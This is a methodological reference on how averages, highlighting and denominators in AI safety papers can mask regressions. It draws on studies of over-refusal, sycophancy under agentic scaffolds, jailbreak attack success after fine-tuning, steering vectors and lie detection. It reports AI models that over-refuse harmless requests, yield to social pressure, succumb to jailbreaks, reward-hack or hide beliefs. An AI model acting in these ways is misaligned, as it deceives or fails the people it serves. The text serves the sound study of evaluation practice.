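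SOT has the lowest harmful score in every column of the main table, so it can lose first place only if usefulness gets more weight. A more useful method overtakes SOT when *k*, the weight on usefulness relative to safety, exceeds SOT's safety lead divided by the other method's usefulness lead. The smallest *k* at which this happens is 0.243/0.0564, or about 4.3, on MetaMathQA with Llama 3.1, where ALPAGASUS, another data filter, passes SOT. The paper's choice of winner is therefore fairly robust to how the two measures are weighted.

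The one exception at equal weights is Gemma 3 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where DSIR's average is 0.897 and SOT's is 0.864. SOT gave slightly fewer harmful answers (11.9% against 13.3%), but its helpfulness rating was lower (4.236 against 4.637). Safety would have to count nearly six times as much as helpfulness for SOT to have the higher average. The researchers disclose that SOT leads on only three of the four tasks with this model.

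### Other combined scores

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, trained three sizes of Qwen 3 to decide when to look up written safety rules. They report a combined score, the harmonic mean of safety, willingness to answer harmless requests, and reasoning. Their final method has the best combined score at every size, but on reasoning it ranks fourth of six methods at the smallest size and fifth at the other two. The same models scored 1.1 to 2.5 points higher on reasoning with the lookup tool alone than they did after the extra training.

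Wang and colleagues report these results and state in a heading that they have not shown a benefit for general reasoning. By this reference's calculation, the final method would also keep first place at every size even if reasoning counted six times as much as each of the other two measures.

A second set of regressions is easier to miss because the over-refusal figure is an average of five tests. For the smallest model, that average was 6.04% before training and 6.00% afterwards.

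| Over-refusal test | Original model | Final method |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 3.20% | **7.60%** |
| WildJailbreak | 0.00% | **2.38%** |
| WildGuardTest | 1.90% | **4.34%** |
| OKTest | 5.33% | **9.67%** |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 19.79% | 5.99% |
| Average | 6.04% | 6.00% |

Over-refusal got worse on four tests, but a large improvement on one other test offset this in the average. Wang and colleagues took their harmless training prompts from OR-Bench-80k, a dataset from the same source as the test that improved, so the model may have learned that benchmark's style. Without that test, average over-refusal rises from 2.6% to 6.0% (this reference's arithmetic). Wang and colleagues include the full table in the paper, but they describe the final method's helpfulness as comparable to the original model's.

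*Safety Anchor* (2026) reports averages better because it never combines the two measures. It tests its defence, SBR, on Qwen 2.5 with four proportions of harmful training data, from 5% to 30%, and averages each measure separately. The average harmful score falls from 68.95 with ordinary fine-tuning to 6.10 with SBR, and average accuracy falls from 95.27% to 94.44%, so readers can see that the defence lowers accuracy by 0.83 points. The averages are also representative, since SBR has the lowest harmful score at all four proportions and never loses more than 1.4 points of accuracy.

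Another option is to combine safety and helpfulness for each answer before averaging. *Beyond Static Alignment* (2026) multiplies an answer's helpfulness, from 0 to 1, by +1 if the answer is safe and −1 if it is unsafe. An unhelpful refusal therefore earns about zero, and a helpful answer to a dangerous request lowers the average. A model can't score well by refusing everything, but the average is still ambiguous. A model that always refused would score about zero, as would one whose answers were all fully helpful but half of them unsafe. The paper also reports safety and helpfulness separately, which resolves the ambiguity.

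The scores that go into an average can also be coarse. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) averages a harmlessness rate and a helpfulness rate, each based on 50 answers, so a single answer can move the combined score by one point. Both rates come from the same reward model with different cut-offs. An answer counts as harmless if its reward is at least −3, so a change from −3.01 to −2.99 affects the harmlessness rate as much as a change from −10 to 0.

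A combined score can also rise because a model has become more cautious, even if it is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, found a similar effect in classifiers that detect rare cases. SMOTE creates artificial examples of the rare class, which makes a classifier predict that class more often. In 636 comparisons, SMOTE beat doing nothing 83.5% of the time on a measure that combines the accuracy rates for the two classes, but only 49.7% of the time on a measure of how well the classifier separates the classes across thresholds. With two strong types of classifier, adjusting the threshold worked better than SMOTE even on the combined measure.

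Safety researchers can run an equivalent check by comparing a new method with a simple way of making the model more cautious. Wang and colleagues used a one-sentence safety reminder in the prompt. On the smallest model, the reminder raised the safety score from 65.66% to 77.85% but doubled over-refusal to 12.53%. Their final method reached 98.87% with over-refusal at 6.00%, so added caution alone doesn't explain its gain.

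### What a bold cell leaves out

The SOT paper marks the best result in each column in red rather than bold. SOT has the best printed result in 19 of the main table's 24 columns: all eight harmful scores, all eight averages and three of the eight usefulness columns. The harmful score makes up half of each average, so a large lead on safety can put both the harmful score and the average in red.

In the other five columns, the red cell belongs to another method. SOT came fourth of ten in one of these columns and seventh in the other four, but no mark shows how far behind it was.

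Highlighting also makes a tiny lead look like a large one. On GSM8K with Llama 3.1, SOT gave 74 harmful answers to 1,000 prompts, ALPAGASUS gave 75 and DSIR gave 76. SOT's helpfulness rating was 4.114 and the runner-up's was 4.112, a total difference of two rating points over 1,000 answers. These gaps give SOT the best result in three columns, including the average. On MetaMathQA with Llama 3, SOT and DSIR tie with a harmful score of 1.8%.

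Even a lead of a point or two may disappear if somebody retrains the models. In *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018) trained one image classifier 74 times and one reading model 370 times without changing their settings. The middle half of the results spanned 0.98 points of accuracy for the classifier and 1.20 for the reading model. The median gaps between successive published results on the same two tests were about as large, at 0.86 and 1.15 points.

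The SOT paper reports no repeat runs. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025), which studies the same problem, reports a spread for both the harmful score and accuracy. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy was 46.8 ± 2.0 with 2,000 training examples and 46.4 ± 1.2 with 2,500. Without the spreads, a reader might take the 0.4-point drop for a regression.

Intharah and colleagues measured how common these habits are in research on SMOTE. Of 71 studies, 42 mark the best value in bold and only 24 give standard deviations, so at least 18 of those that use bold give none. Significance tests appear in 52 studies. Of the 69 studies that propose a method, 68 report that method as the best overall, though 41 of these state an exception. Intharah and colleagues chose the studies by hand, favouring influential papers on tabular data, so the rates may differ in safety research.

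Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined the related claim that a model is "state of the art", which often appears in more than 30% of abstracts at major AI conferences. Oh compared pairs of leading models on ten public leaderboards and applied three checks to whichever model had the better mean:

- Its lead is more than a fifth of the standard deviation of the gap across tasks.
- It wins on more than 60% of tasks.
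- Its lead survives the removal of any fifth of the tasks.

The better model failed at least one check in 39% to 75% of pairs, depending on the leaderboard, and in more than half of pairs overall. Requiring a model to pass all three is fairly strict. On MMLU, a broad exam for language models, the better model failed at least one check in 39% of pairs, but the failure rate for any single check was no more than about 35%. Oh argues only that authors should claim less when a model fails a check, not that a model must pass every one.

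### Marking ties and losses

Authors can keep bold type but change the rule for using it. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for tabular data, puts every method in bold unless it is significantly worse than the best, after correcting for the number of comparisons, and marks the best average in green. Under a similar rule, SOT, ALPAGASUS and DSIR would probably all be bold for harmful answers on GSM8K with Llama 3.1, since they differ by only one or two answers in 1,000.

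Small tests can miss real regressions. With only 50 prompts per method, many regressions would be bolded along with the best result, so authors who use this bolding rule should also print confidence intervals.

Bolding ties also does little to draw attention to losses. *Statistical multi-metric evaluation and visualization of LLM system predictive performance* (2025) describes a table that marks them with colour. Each row compares two systems and each column is a measure. A cell is white if the difference is not significant, and otherwise red or blue depending on which system won. If higher is better on every measure, a row with both colours shows that each system is better on at least one measure. For SOT and ordinary fine-tuning on Gemma 3's AGNews task, with the harmful score reversed so that higher is better, this table would show the 8.1-point loss of accuracy in one colour and the safety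 gain in the other.

The wording of the claim matters as much as the formatting. In *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research*, Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues (2025) list "our method is better" among the pitfalls of experimental design, because "better" can mean many things, and advise researchers to specify where, how and why a method works. Oh suggests replacing "state-of-the-art" with a factual phrase such as "achieves lowest average error", along with win rates and effect sizes. An abstract summarizing SOT's main table could report that the method had the lowest harmful score in all eight comparisons and was less useful than ordinary fine-tuning in four.

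## Averages across models and test items

Averaging can hide a regression even when researchers use a single measure, because two models, or two questions, can respond to the same change in opposite ways. For example, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested scaffolds, which are programs that split a task into steps and pass each step through a language model. A post about the study's original results, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, reported that three scaffolds reduced sycophancy by an average of 2.1 to 2.5 percentage points. But under one of them, Claude Opus 4.6's score for resisting sycophancy fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. Gringras highlighted both changes in the post and in the paper's key findings.

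### One scaffold, five models

The sycophancy test has 500 multiple-choice opinion questions from a collection that Anthropic generated with a language model. Each question puts some social pressure on the model being tested, for example by including the user's strong opinion. The score is the share of answers in which the model resists the pressure, so higher is better.

Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds. With ReAct, the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools such as a calculator. With the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first answer, and the first copy can revise it once. With map-reduce, the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers each separately and combines the answers.

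Six models originally gave 12,000 answers. Gringras later found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced the 2,000 answers labelled Gemini 3 Pro, and that 66 of GPT-5.2's records contained the wrong question. The revised paper excludes both sets, so the table below covers five models and 9,934 answers. Bold marks a regression from the model's score without a scaffold.

| Model | No scaffold | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce | Change with map-reduce |
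|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | **41.6%** | 45.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | **47.2%** | 50.2% | **32.2%** | **−16.8** |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 41.4% | 37.0% | **30.4%** | **−4.2** |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | **30.0%** | **31.8%** | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | **10.8%** | 15.6% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All answers | 33.8% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

The average gains are now 0.3 points for ReAct, 2.1 for multi-agent and 0.4 for map-reduce, and only the multi-agent gain is statistically significant. Most of map-reduce's original gain must have come from the mislabelled Gemini answers. An original average gain of at least 2.1 points over six models requires a total of at least 12.6, and the five remaining models contribute only 2.3. If those five models' scores barely changed in the revision, the score for the Gemini answers rose by 10 points or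 more (this reference's arithmetic).

The changes cancel because an average adds them up with their signs:

mean change = (3.3 − 16.8 − 4.2 + 1.2 + 18.8)/5 = about 0.5 points better

mean size of change, ignoring signs = (3.3 + 16.8 + 4.2 + 1.2 + 18.8)/5 = about 8.9 points

ReAct is a milder case. Its average is slightly positive even though four of the five models got slightly worse, because DeepSeek's gain of 6.8 points outweighs their combined losses.

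Gringras used an interaction test to check whether the differences between models could be due to chance. The test assumes that each scaffold changes the odds of a non-sycophantic answer by the same factor in every model. Under that assumption, the test statistic would average about 12, and the probability of a value as high as the observed 183.9 would be less than 1 in 10³². The two largest changes are also clear on their own. Assuming the answers are independent, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 11 to 23 points for Opus's fall and 14 to 24 points for Llama's rise (this reference's arithmetic).

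It is less certain why the models moved in opposite directions. The wording of the sub-questions may be one reason. In an exploratory analysis, Gringras found that Opus mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in its sub-questions for 50.4% of items, and Llama for only 25.8%. Opus resisted the pressure on 18.7% of the items where it mentioned these details and 46.0% of those where it didn't. But DeepSeek mentioned them most often, for 58.0% of items, and lost only 4.2 points. Gringras cautions that the analysis doesn't establish a cause, since the questions that prompted such mentions may have differed from the rest.

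Starting scores may also matter, since Opus had the most room to fall and Llama the most room to rise. Map-reduce narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 38 points to 16. Gringras also built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, and discloses that this could have subtly affected the results. A replication using software built with another model would help check this.

### Reversals among test items

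Averaging over questions hid more changes than averaging over models. Of the 2,473 answers that Gringras could compare, map-reduce changed 336 from sycophantic to non-sycophantic and 330 the other way. About 27% of the answers changed, for a net gain of six (this reference's calculation). The 330 are negative flips, described in "From a results table to a headline claim", and some are probably noise.

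A benchmark can also mix types of question whose scores move in different directions. BBQ, a test of social bias, asks questions about short passages. Some passages contain the answer, while others are ambiguous, so the right answer is that there isn't enough information. With the multi-agent scaffold, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on the ambiguous passages but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on the others. A researcher who reported only the ambiguous half could claim a reduction in bias. An average of both halves would show a loss, but not that it came entirely from the passages that contain the answer.

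In a related experiment, Gringras instructed models to look for bias, using prompts of varying strength. On passages that contained the answer, the share of "unknown" replies rose from 9.4% without these instructions to 31.6% with the most aggressive version. Looking for bias appears to have made models less likely to give any answer, including a correct one.

A combined score can also hide a regression when it covers more questions of one type than another. Gringras's refusal benchmark combines 375 harmless prompts and 125 harmful ones into one score. Map-reduce raised this score by 8.4 points on average. GPT-5.2 improved, with over-refusal falling from 57.1% to 37.1%. But Llama 4 also refused fewer of the harmful prompts, with its rate falling from 94.4% to 83.2%. Because a quarter of the prompts are harmful, that 11.2-point regression lowers the combined score by 2.8 points, and a 3.7-point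 fall in over-refusal would offset it (this reference's arithmetic).

### Steering vectors that push the wrong way

Researchers found similar reversals when they used steering vectors to change a model's behaviour. As a language model processes text, it computes lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations to encourage a trait such as honesty. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) observed that earlier work had mostly reported average effects. They tested how reliably the vectors worked on individual inputs.

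They used 40 datasets, most of them about a model's persona, and two models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Each question had two possible answers, one of which expressed the trait. For each question *i*, they recorded the activations with the trait's answer (*aᵢ⁺*) and with the other answer (*aᵢ⁻*), then averaged the differences over *n* questions:

steering vector = (1/*n*) Σ (*aᵢ⁺* − *aᵢ⁻*)

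Tan and colleagues added this vector to the model's activations at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 times its original size. At each strength, they measured how strongly the model favoured the answer that matched the trait over the other answer. The input's steerability is the slope of a line fitted to the seven results. If the slope is negative, the vector pushes the model away from the intended trait, and they call the input anti-steerable.

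Every dataset had a wide range of slopes, and in several of them almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. An average can still look good when the vector shifts many inputs the wrong way. Suppose a vector meant to encourage honesty raises the honest answer's lead by two units on 70 questions and lowers it by two units on 30. The average is a gain of 0.8 units, even though the vector made the model less inclined to be honest on those 30 questions.

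A share of negative slopes near 50% is hard to interpret, because a vector with no effect would also produce about as many negative slopes as positive ones. However, Tan and colleagues found that datasets with weak average steering often had two clusters of inputs, sometimes with one below zero, which suggests that some vectors had real effects in both directions. A negative slope also doesn't mean that the model's final answer changed, because the model's preference for an answer can weaken without reversing.

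The answer labels explained part of the variation. Steering often worked better when the trait's answer was labelled "A" rather than "B", or the reverse, depending on the dataset. This happened even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels when they built the vectors. Steerability was also similar across the two models (a rank correlation of 0.77), which suggests that the datasets were the main source of the variation. The study covers only multiple-choice questions and two fairly small models.

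Later work gives some idea of when steering fails. A steering vector is itself an average of activation differences, and a thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), links its reliability to how well those differences agree. If they point in many directions, their mean may represent few of the inputs. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) grouped the prompts on which steering did not produce the intended answer. In the largest group, which made up 30% to 90% of the failures depending on the task, the activations pointed away from the steering direction. The paper interprets this as the model not representing the concept for those prompts. Prompts on which steering fails are not necessarily anti-steerable, because steering can fail without making the model's behaviour worse.

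### The 4% gain in Discovering Latent Knowledge

Instead of changing a model's activations, researchers can try to read them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for what a model internally represents as true, without telling their method any correct answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one answering "yes" and the other "no". It then trains a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations and gives each statement a probability of being true. Training minimises this quantity, averaged over the questions:

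loss = [*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + min{*p*(yes), *p*(no)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second is zero when the probe is certain that one of the statements is false, which prevents the probe from assigning 50% to everything.

According to the abstract, CCS beat the models' own answers by 4% on average across six models and ten datasets. The main results table compares them in more detail. Each figure below is an average over the ten datasets and about nine wordings of each question.

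| Model | Accuracy of the model's own answers | Accuracy of CCS | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | **−2.2** |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | +2.2 |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | +5.7 |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | +12.7 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | +1.7 |
| T0 | 90.5% | 77.6% | **−12.9** |
| Mean without T0, as published | 67.2% | 71.2% | +4.0 |
| Mean of all six (this reference's arithmetic) | 71.1% | 72.3% | +1.2 |

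The 4-point gain is an average over five of the six models. Burns and colleagues left out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test questions. That is a good reason, and they disclose it in the text and beneath the table. They also mention the regression on RoBERTa. But someone who read only the abstract would not know that CCS did worse than the baseline on two of the six models, or that T5 accounts for nearly two-thirds of the total gain across the five that were averaged. Without T5, the mean gain over the other four is 1.9 points.

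Burns and colleagues made the comparison harder for CCS by adjusting the models' own answers so that each of the two options came up equally often, which raised the baseline from 62.8% to 67.2%. CCS would have gained 8.4 points over the unadjusted answers. Another choice made the comparison easier. CCS sorts statements into two groups without identifying which group is true, and Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy on each test set, so CCS could not score below 50%.

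A second average in the paper hides a smaller regression. To test whether CCS still works when a model's answers become unreliable, Burns and colleagues put a series of absurd answers before each question. UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell by 9.5 points, but CCS gained 1.7 on that model. Across the five models, CCS averaged 71.2% both with and without the absurd answers, but it lost 3.1 points on DeBERTa, whose own accuracy fell by only 0.8. The full results are in an appendix.

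### What the critics found

Later critics questioned whether CCS finds knowledge. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can achieve a perfect score on the CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question. For example, a probe could give the "yes" statement a probability of 1 if the question has an even number of words and 0 if it doesn't, and give the "no" statement the opposite. The two probabilities then add up to one and one of them is zero, so both terms of the loss are zero. The proof does not show that training will find such a probe.

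Researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to chance, and many contrast-consistent search (CCS) probes identified the added word perfectly. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment.

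In a third experiment, the prompt only hinted at Alice's views about companies. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting values, but almost half of them learned to predict her opinion on the questions about companies. An average accuracy over all the probes would fall between the accuracy of this group and that of the rest, and would describe neither group well.

Farquhar and colleagues also cite Emmons's observation that a much simpler method is 97% to 98% as effective in the original experiments. It finds the direction along which the activation differences vary most and divides the statements by where they fall along it. In Burns and colleagues' published results, this method also averages 70.1% over the same five models, but it scores below the baseline on UnifiedQA instead of RoBERTa. The similar averages suggest that most of the accuracy comes from using paired statements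 and that the special loss adds little.

Other researchers have focused on the choice of data. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that CCS removes the most obvious difference between the paired statements, the wording of the answer, but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) found that much of the variation in CCS's performance came from datasets that failed to isolate exactly one difference. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) observes that CCS still needs datasets with clear positive and negative cases. An average over ten datasets therefore combines some that suit the method with others that don't.

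Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on models that lie, but suggested lie detection as a future stress test. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four newer lie detectors, two of which use activations. Across 31 models prompted to lie, all four detectors did better on the more capable models. But Cooney also trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs, and both activation-based detectors did much worse on these. The only detector that remained strong uses the model's written reasoning, and its advantage is partly an artefact, because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe. "Choosing what to compare against" covers probes that use sparse autoencoders, another way to analyse activations.

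### When an average over models is enough

An average is a fair summary when the models respond similarly. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) asked six models whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine and then contradicted each answer. All six became less accurate, by 3.5 to 8.5 points, so the mean fall of 6.3 points is reasonably close to the fall in each model.

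The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. Jittham also reports that 19.4% of answers changed from right to wrong and 6.1% from wrong to right, which implies a fall of about 13 points. The two results would agree only if the models' first answers had been about seven points more accurate in this condition than in the baseline. The paper also gives a mean rise of 12.8 points in the share of reviews that the models called genuine, but this reference calculates a mean of 11.2 from the paper's per-model table. Readers can spot this discrepancy because Jittham published each model's result.

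The table below adds three summaries to the averages in this section. They were calculated for this report from the published scores, with equal weight for each model, so the means can differ from the published ones by a tenth of a point. Positive changes are improvements.

| Comparison | Mean change | Range across models | Models better / worse | 95% interval for similar models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
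| ReAct, resisting sycophancy | +0.3 | −2.2 to +6.8 | 1 / 4 | −4.2 to +4.9 |
| Multi-agent, resisting sycophancy | +2.2 | −0.4 to +4.6 | 4 / 1 | −0.2 to +4.5 |
| Map-reduce, resisting sycophancy | +0.5 | −16.8 to +18.8 | 3 / 2 | −15.5 to +16.5 |
| CCS, without T0 | +4.0 | −2.2 to +12.7 | 4 / 1 | −2.9 to +11.0 |
| Contradicting the model, accuracy | −6.3 | −8.5 to −3.5 | 0 / 6 | −8.0 to −4.5 |

The last column treats the models, rather than the questions, as the sample:

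interval = mean change ± *t* × *s*/√*m*

Here *m* is the number of models, *s* is the standard deviation of their changes, and *t* is 2.78 for five models and 2.57 for six. These intervals are rough, since nobody picked the models at random, but unlike the usual significance test, they estimate how much the average change might vary with other models. Gringras's test of the multi-agent scaffold suggests that these five models would probably still improve on average with new questions. It is less clear whether other models would improve, because five models are a small sample, and adding thousands of questions would not change that.

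Even when all models change in the same direction, the size of the change can differ widely. When Gringras used the most aggressive prompts about bias, accuracy on BBQ fell in all six models, but it fell by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. The mean fall of 9.7 points (this reference's arithmetic) greatly overstates the drop for Opus and greatly understates it for Mistral.

An average over models can also be the right summary when only the total matters. A company that divides its traffic equally among the five models in the sycophancy test could switch to map-reduce and get about as many sycophantic answers as before. If it sent most of its traffic to Opus, it would need to weight the average by traffic, and the weighted average would show a large regression. A company that uses a single model has little use for the average. Across all four of Gringras's safety benchmarks, map-reduce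 produced one extra unsafe answer for every 14 queries on average, but one for every six or seven with Opus and DeepSeek, while Llama 4 and Gemini 3 Pro improved slightly.

The extra summaries reveal different problems. For map-reduce, whose mean change is close to zero, the range is enough to warn readers. For ReAct, the count of reversals is more useful because it shows that most models got worse, though each of the four declines is small enough to be chance. A per-model plot, with a line from each model's old score to its new one, gives the most information. For map-reduce, the lines would converge, and readers could see that the best model's score fell while the worst model's rose.

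With thousands of test items, a line for each would be unreadable. Researchers can instead plot the distribution of changes and report the share of items that got worse, as Tan and colleagues did for steering.

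## Gains measured against different denominators

Even without averaging, one result can support very different claims, because a percentage depends on its denominator. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reported that extra training on maths caused "only a marginal increase" in its model's attack success rate, which rose from 0.0% to 8.3%. Readers on an online forum disagreed about whether that was marginal, depending on which comparison they made.

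### Making pretraining data safer

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, much of it from the web. In instruction tuning, it learns to answer requests and refuse harmful ones. Maini and colleagues moved some of the safety training into pretraining, because later training can easily undo what a model learns in instruction tuning. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) cites evidence that ordinary safety training often affects only the first few words of a reply.

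Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text for harm from 0 to 5, then used a language model to rewrite text scored 1 to 3 to explain the dangers. They turned text scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and turned those dialogues into moral lessons. They also scattered a special marker through unsafe passages so the models would learn to associate the marker with harm.

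SafeBeam uses the marker to generate answers more safely. At each step, it considers several continuations and checks how likely the marker is to come after each one. It discards the half where the marker is most likely and keeps the most likely continuation from the rest.

Every model then had almost the same instruction tuning, including examples of refusals. Finally, the researchers trained them on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, to see whether harmless training would weaken the models' safety. The table below shows the attack success rates that forum readers quoted from the paper's main chart. The paper's text gives matching figures of 44%, 11%, 38.8% and 8.3%.

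| Model | After pretraining | After instruction tuning | After maths training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Safety pretraining | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Safety pretraining with SafeBeam | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

### The dispute over "marginal"

One forum reader called the phrase misleading, since maths training had brought back most of the harmful behaviour in all three cases. Another suggested that Maini and colleagues might have meant the absolute rise, which was 8.3 points with SafeBeam and 37.2 points for the standard model. This reader agreed that the wording was debatable, but found the results exciting because safety pretraining had the lowest rates at every stage.

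The table below describes the rise in four ways (this reference's arithmetic).

| Measure of the rise | Standard | Safety pretraining | With SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute rise | 37.2 points | 22.3 points | 8.3 points |
| Final rate ÷ rate before maths training | 24 | 33 | Undefined |
| Final rate ÷ rate after pretraining | 88% | 80% | 72% |
| Absolute rise ÷ share of attacks that had failed | 38% | 22% | 8% |

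The second row is the least useful. It makes safety pretraining look worse than standard pretraining only because the starting rate was so low. If the starting rate had been 1.0% instead of 0.7%, the final rate would have been 23 times the starting rate instead of 33 times. For SafeBeam, the calculation requires dividing by zero.

Maini and colleagues also described the standard models' rate as "nearly quadrupling", which the first reader could not reconcile with a 24-fold rise. The paper contains ratios of about four, but they compare two models at the same stage. For example, the standard base model's 44% is four times the safety-pretrained model's 11%.

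The first reader preferred the third row, which measures how far each model went back towards its behaviour before instruction tuning. By this measure, safety pretraining helped the models resist maths training only a little. If the SafeBeam model had returned to 88% of its earlier rate, as the standard model did, it would have ended at 10.2% instead of 8.3%. Its lower start would then explain 28.6 of the 30.5 points between the two final rates, and better resistance only 1.9. If the calculation is done in the opposite order, resistance explains 7.2 points, still less than a quarter of the gap (this reference's arithmetic).

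The two rates in the third row come from different tests. A model that has only been pretrained can't reliably follow requests, so Maini and colleagues rewrote the harmful requests as text to complete. Some of the difference between 11.6% and 8.3% may therefore come from the change of format.

The final rate matters most to someone who plans to fine-tune one of these models and release it, and 83 successful attacks per 1,000 is far better than 388. This difference supports the claim that safety pretraining produces a safer model after harmless fine-tuning. The third row is more relevant to a researcher who wants to know whether safety pretraining makes instruction tuning last longer, and the evidence there is much weaker.

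The results also fit Maini and colleagues' theory, which compares a model to an onion, with habits from instruction tuning in the outer layers and habits from pretraining at the core. If later training peels off the outer layers, a model with a safer core should end up safer even if it loses just as much of its instruction tuning as other models.

The description "marginal" is hard to defend on any of these readings. With SafeBeam, the model went from resisting every attack to failing to resist about one in 12. After maths training, the attack success rate against it was five times the standard model's rate before maths training.

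### What the abstract compares

According to the abstract, safety pretraining reduces attack success rates "from 38.8% to 8.4%". Both figures are from after the maths training, and the second depends on SafeBeam, but the abstract mentions neither condition. (The introduction gives 8.3%.) The conference version of *Safety Pretraining* has the same headline claim. Other rows and columns would have produced different claims:

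| Stage | Reduction from safety pretraining alone | Reduction with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 15.3 points (35%) | 32.5 points (74%) |
| After instruction tuning | 0.9 points (56%) | 1.6 points (100%) |
| After maths training | 15.8 points (41%) | 30.5 points (79%) |

An author could report the same cell as a 100% reduction or a 1.6-point reduction. The abstract's comparison is reasonable, since developers often fine-tune models and the test after instruction tuning was too easy to show differences between the models. But for a developer who didn't use SafeBeam, the relative reduction would shrink by more than half in the first row of the middle column and by nearly half in the last.

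The abstract also claims "no performance degradation". Average accuracy on nine standard benchmarks was 42.8% with ordinary data and 42.9% with the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons. Five scores rose and four fell. The largest relative fall was on GSM8K, from 7.0% to 4.7%, a loss of 2.3 points or a third of the correct answers. If the researchers used all 1,319 test questions, the 95% confidence interval for the fall is about 0.5 to 4.1 points, but the fall would not be significant after correction for nine comparisons (both results are this reference's arithmetic). The introduction discloses "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal", but the results section concludes that safety pretraining does not seem to increase over-refusal.

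Denominators also matter in the paper's analysis of which data helped most. Training only on the safest text raised the final attack success rate from 38.8% to 43.8%. Adding rewritten text then lowered it to 33.6%, refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and finally moral lessons lowered it to 20.0%. The paper says in a heading that moral education "brings the largest gain", but its 5.1-point reduction is the smallest of the three. Refusals gave the largest relative reduction, at 25%, and rewritten text gave the largest absolute one, at 10.2 points. The rate was lowest after the moral lessons because the researchers added them last.

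Later results are hard to compare with these. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports an attack success rate near zero after harmless fine-tuning, which it attempts to achieve by pretraining models to reflect on safety. But the researchers also mixed about 30 of each model's own instruction-tuning examples into the new training data and ended each test prompt with a marker that starts the reflection. Maini and colleagues trained on GSM8K without a similar reminder, so the lower rate may not come from better pretraining.

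### The share of headroom closed

Another option is to divide an improvement by the largest improvement possible. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) calls the distance between a model's score and a perfect score its safety headroom, and measures how much of that distance AI agents could close.

The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and other agents' results, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the model on three to five safety benchmarks, and the agent tried again. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in total.

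Scores run from 0 to 1, with 1 the best. For each benchmark:

share of headroom closed = (new score − baseline score)/(1 − baseline score)

The baseline is the model before the agent's training. If the model's score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 out of a maximum of 1, the method has closed half of the headroom. A negative share of headroom closed is a regression. A method's total is the geometric mean of its shares across benchmarks.

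If any share is zero or negative, Chen and colleagues set the total to zero. The best methods' totals ranged from 26% of the headroom for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its success is measured. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, these totals are probably somewhat too high, because each is the best of roughly 150 noisy results. If 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would typically be more than two and a half standard errors above that method's true value.

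An earlier ratio of this kind is "performance gap recovered", which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023 to study whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one. They compared the strong model trained on the weak model's answers with the weak model itself and with the strong model trained on correct answers:

performance gap recovered = (strong model with weak supervision − weak model)/(strong model with correct answers − weak model)

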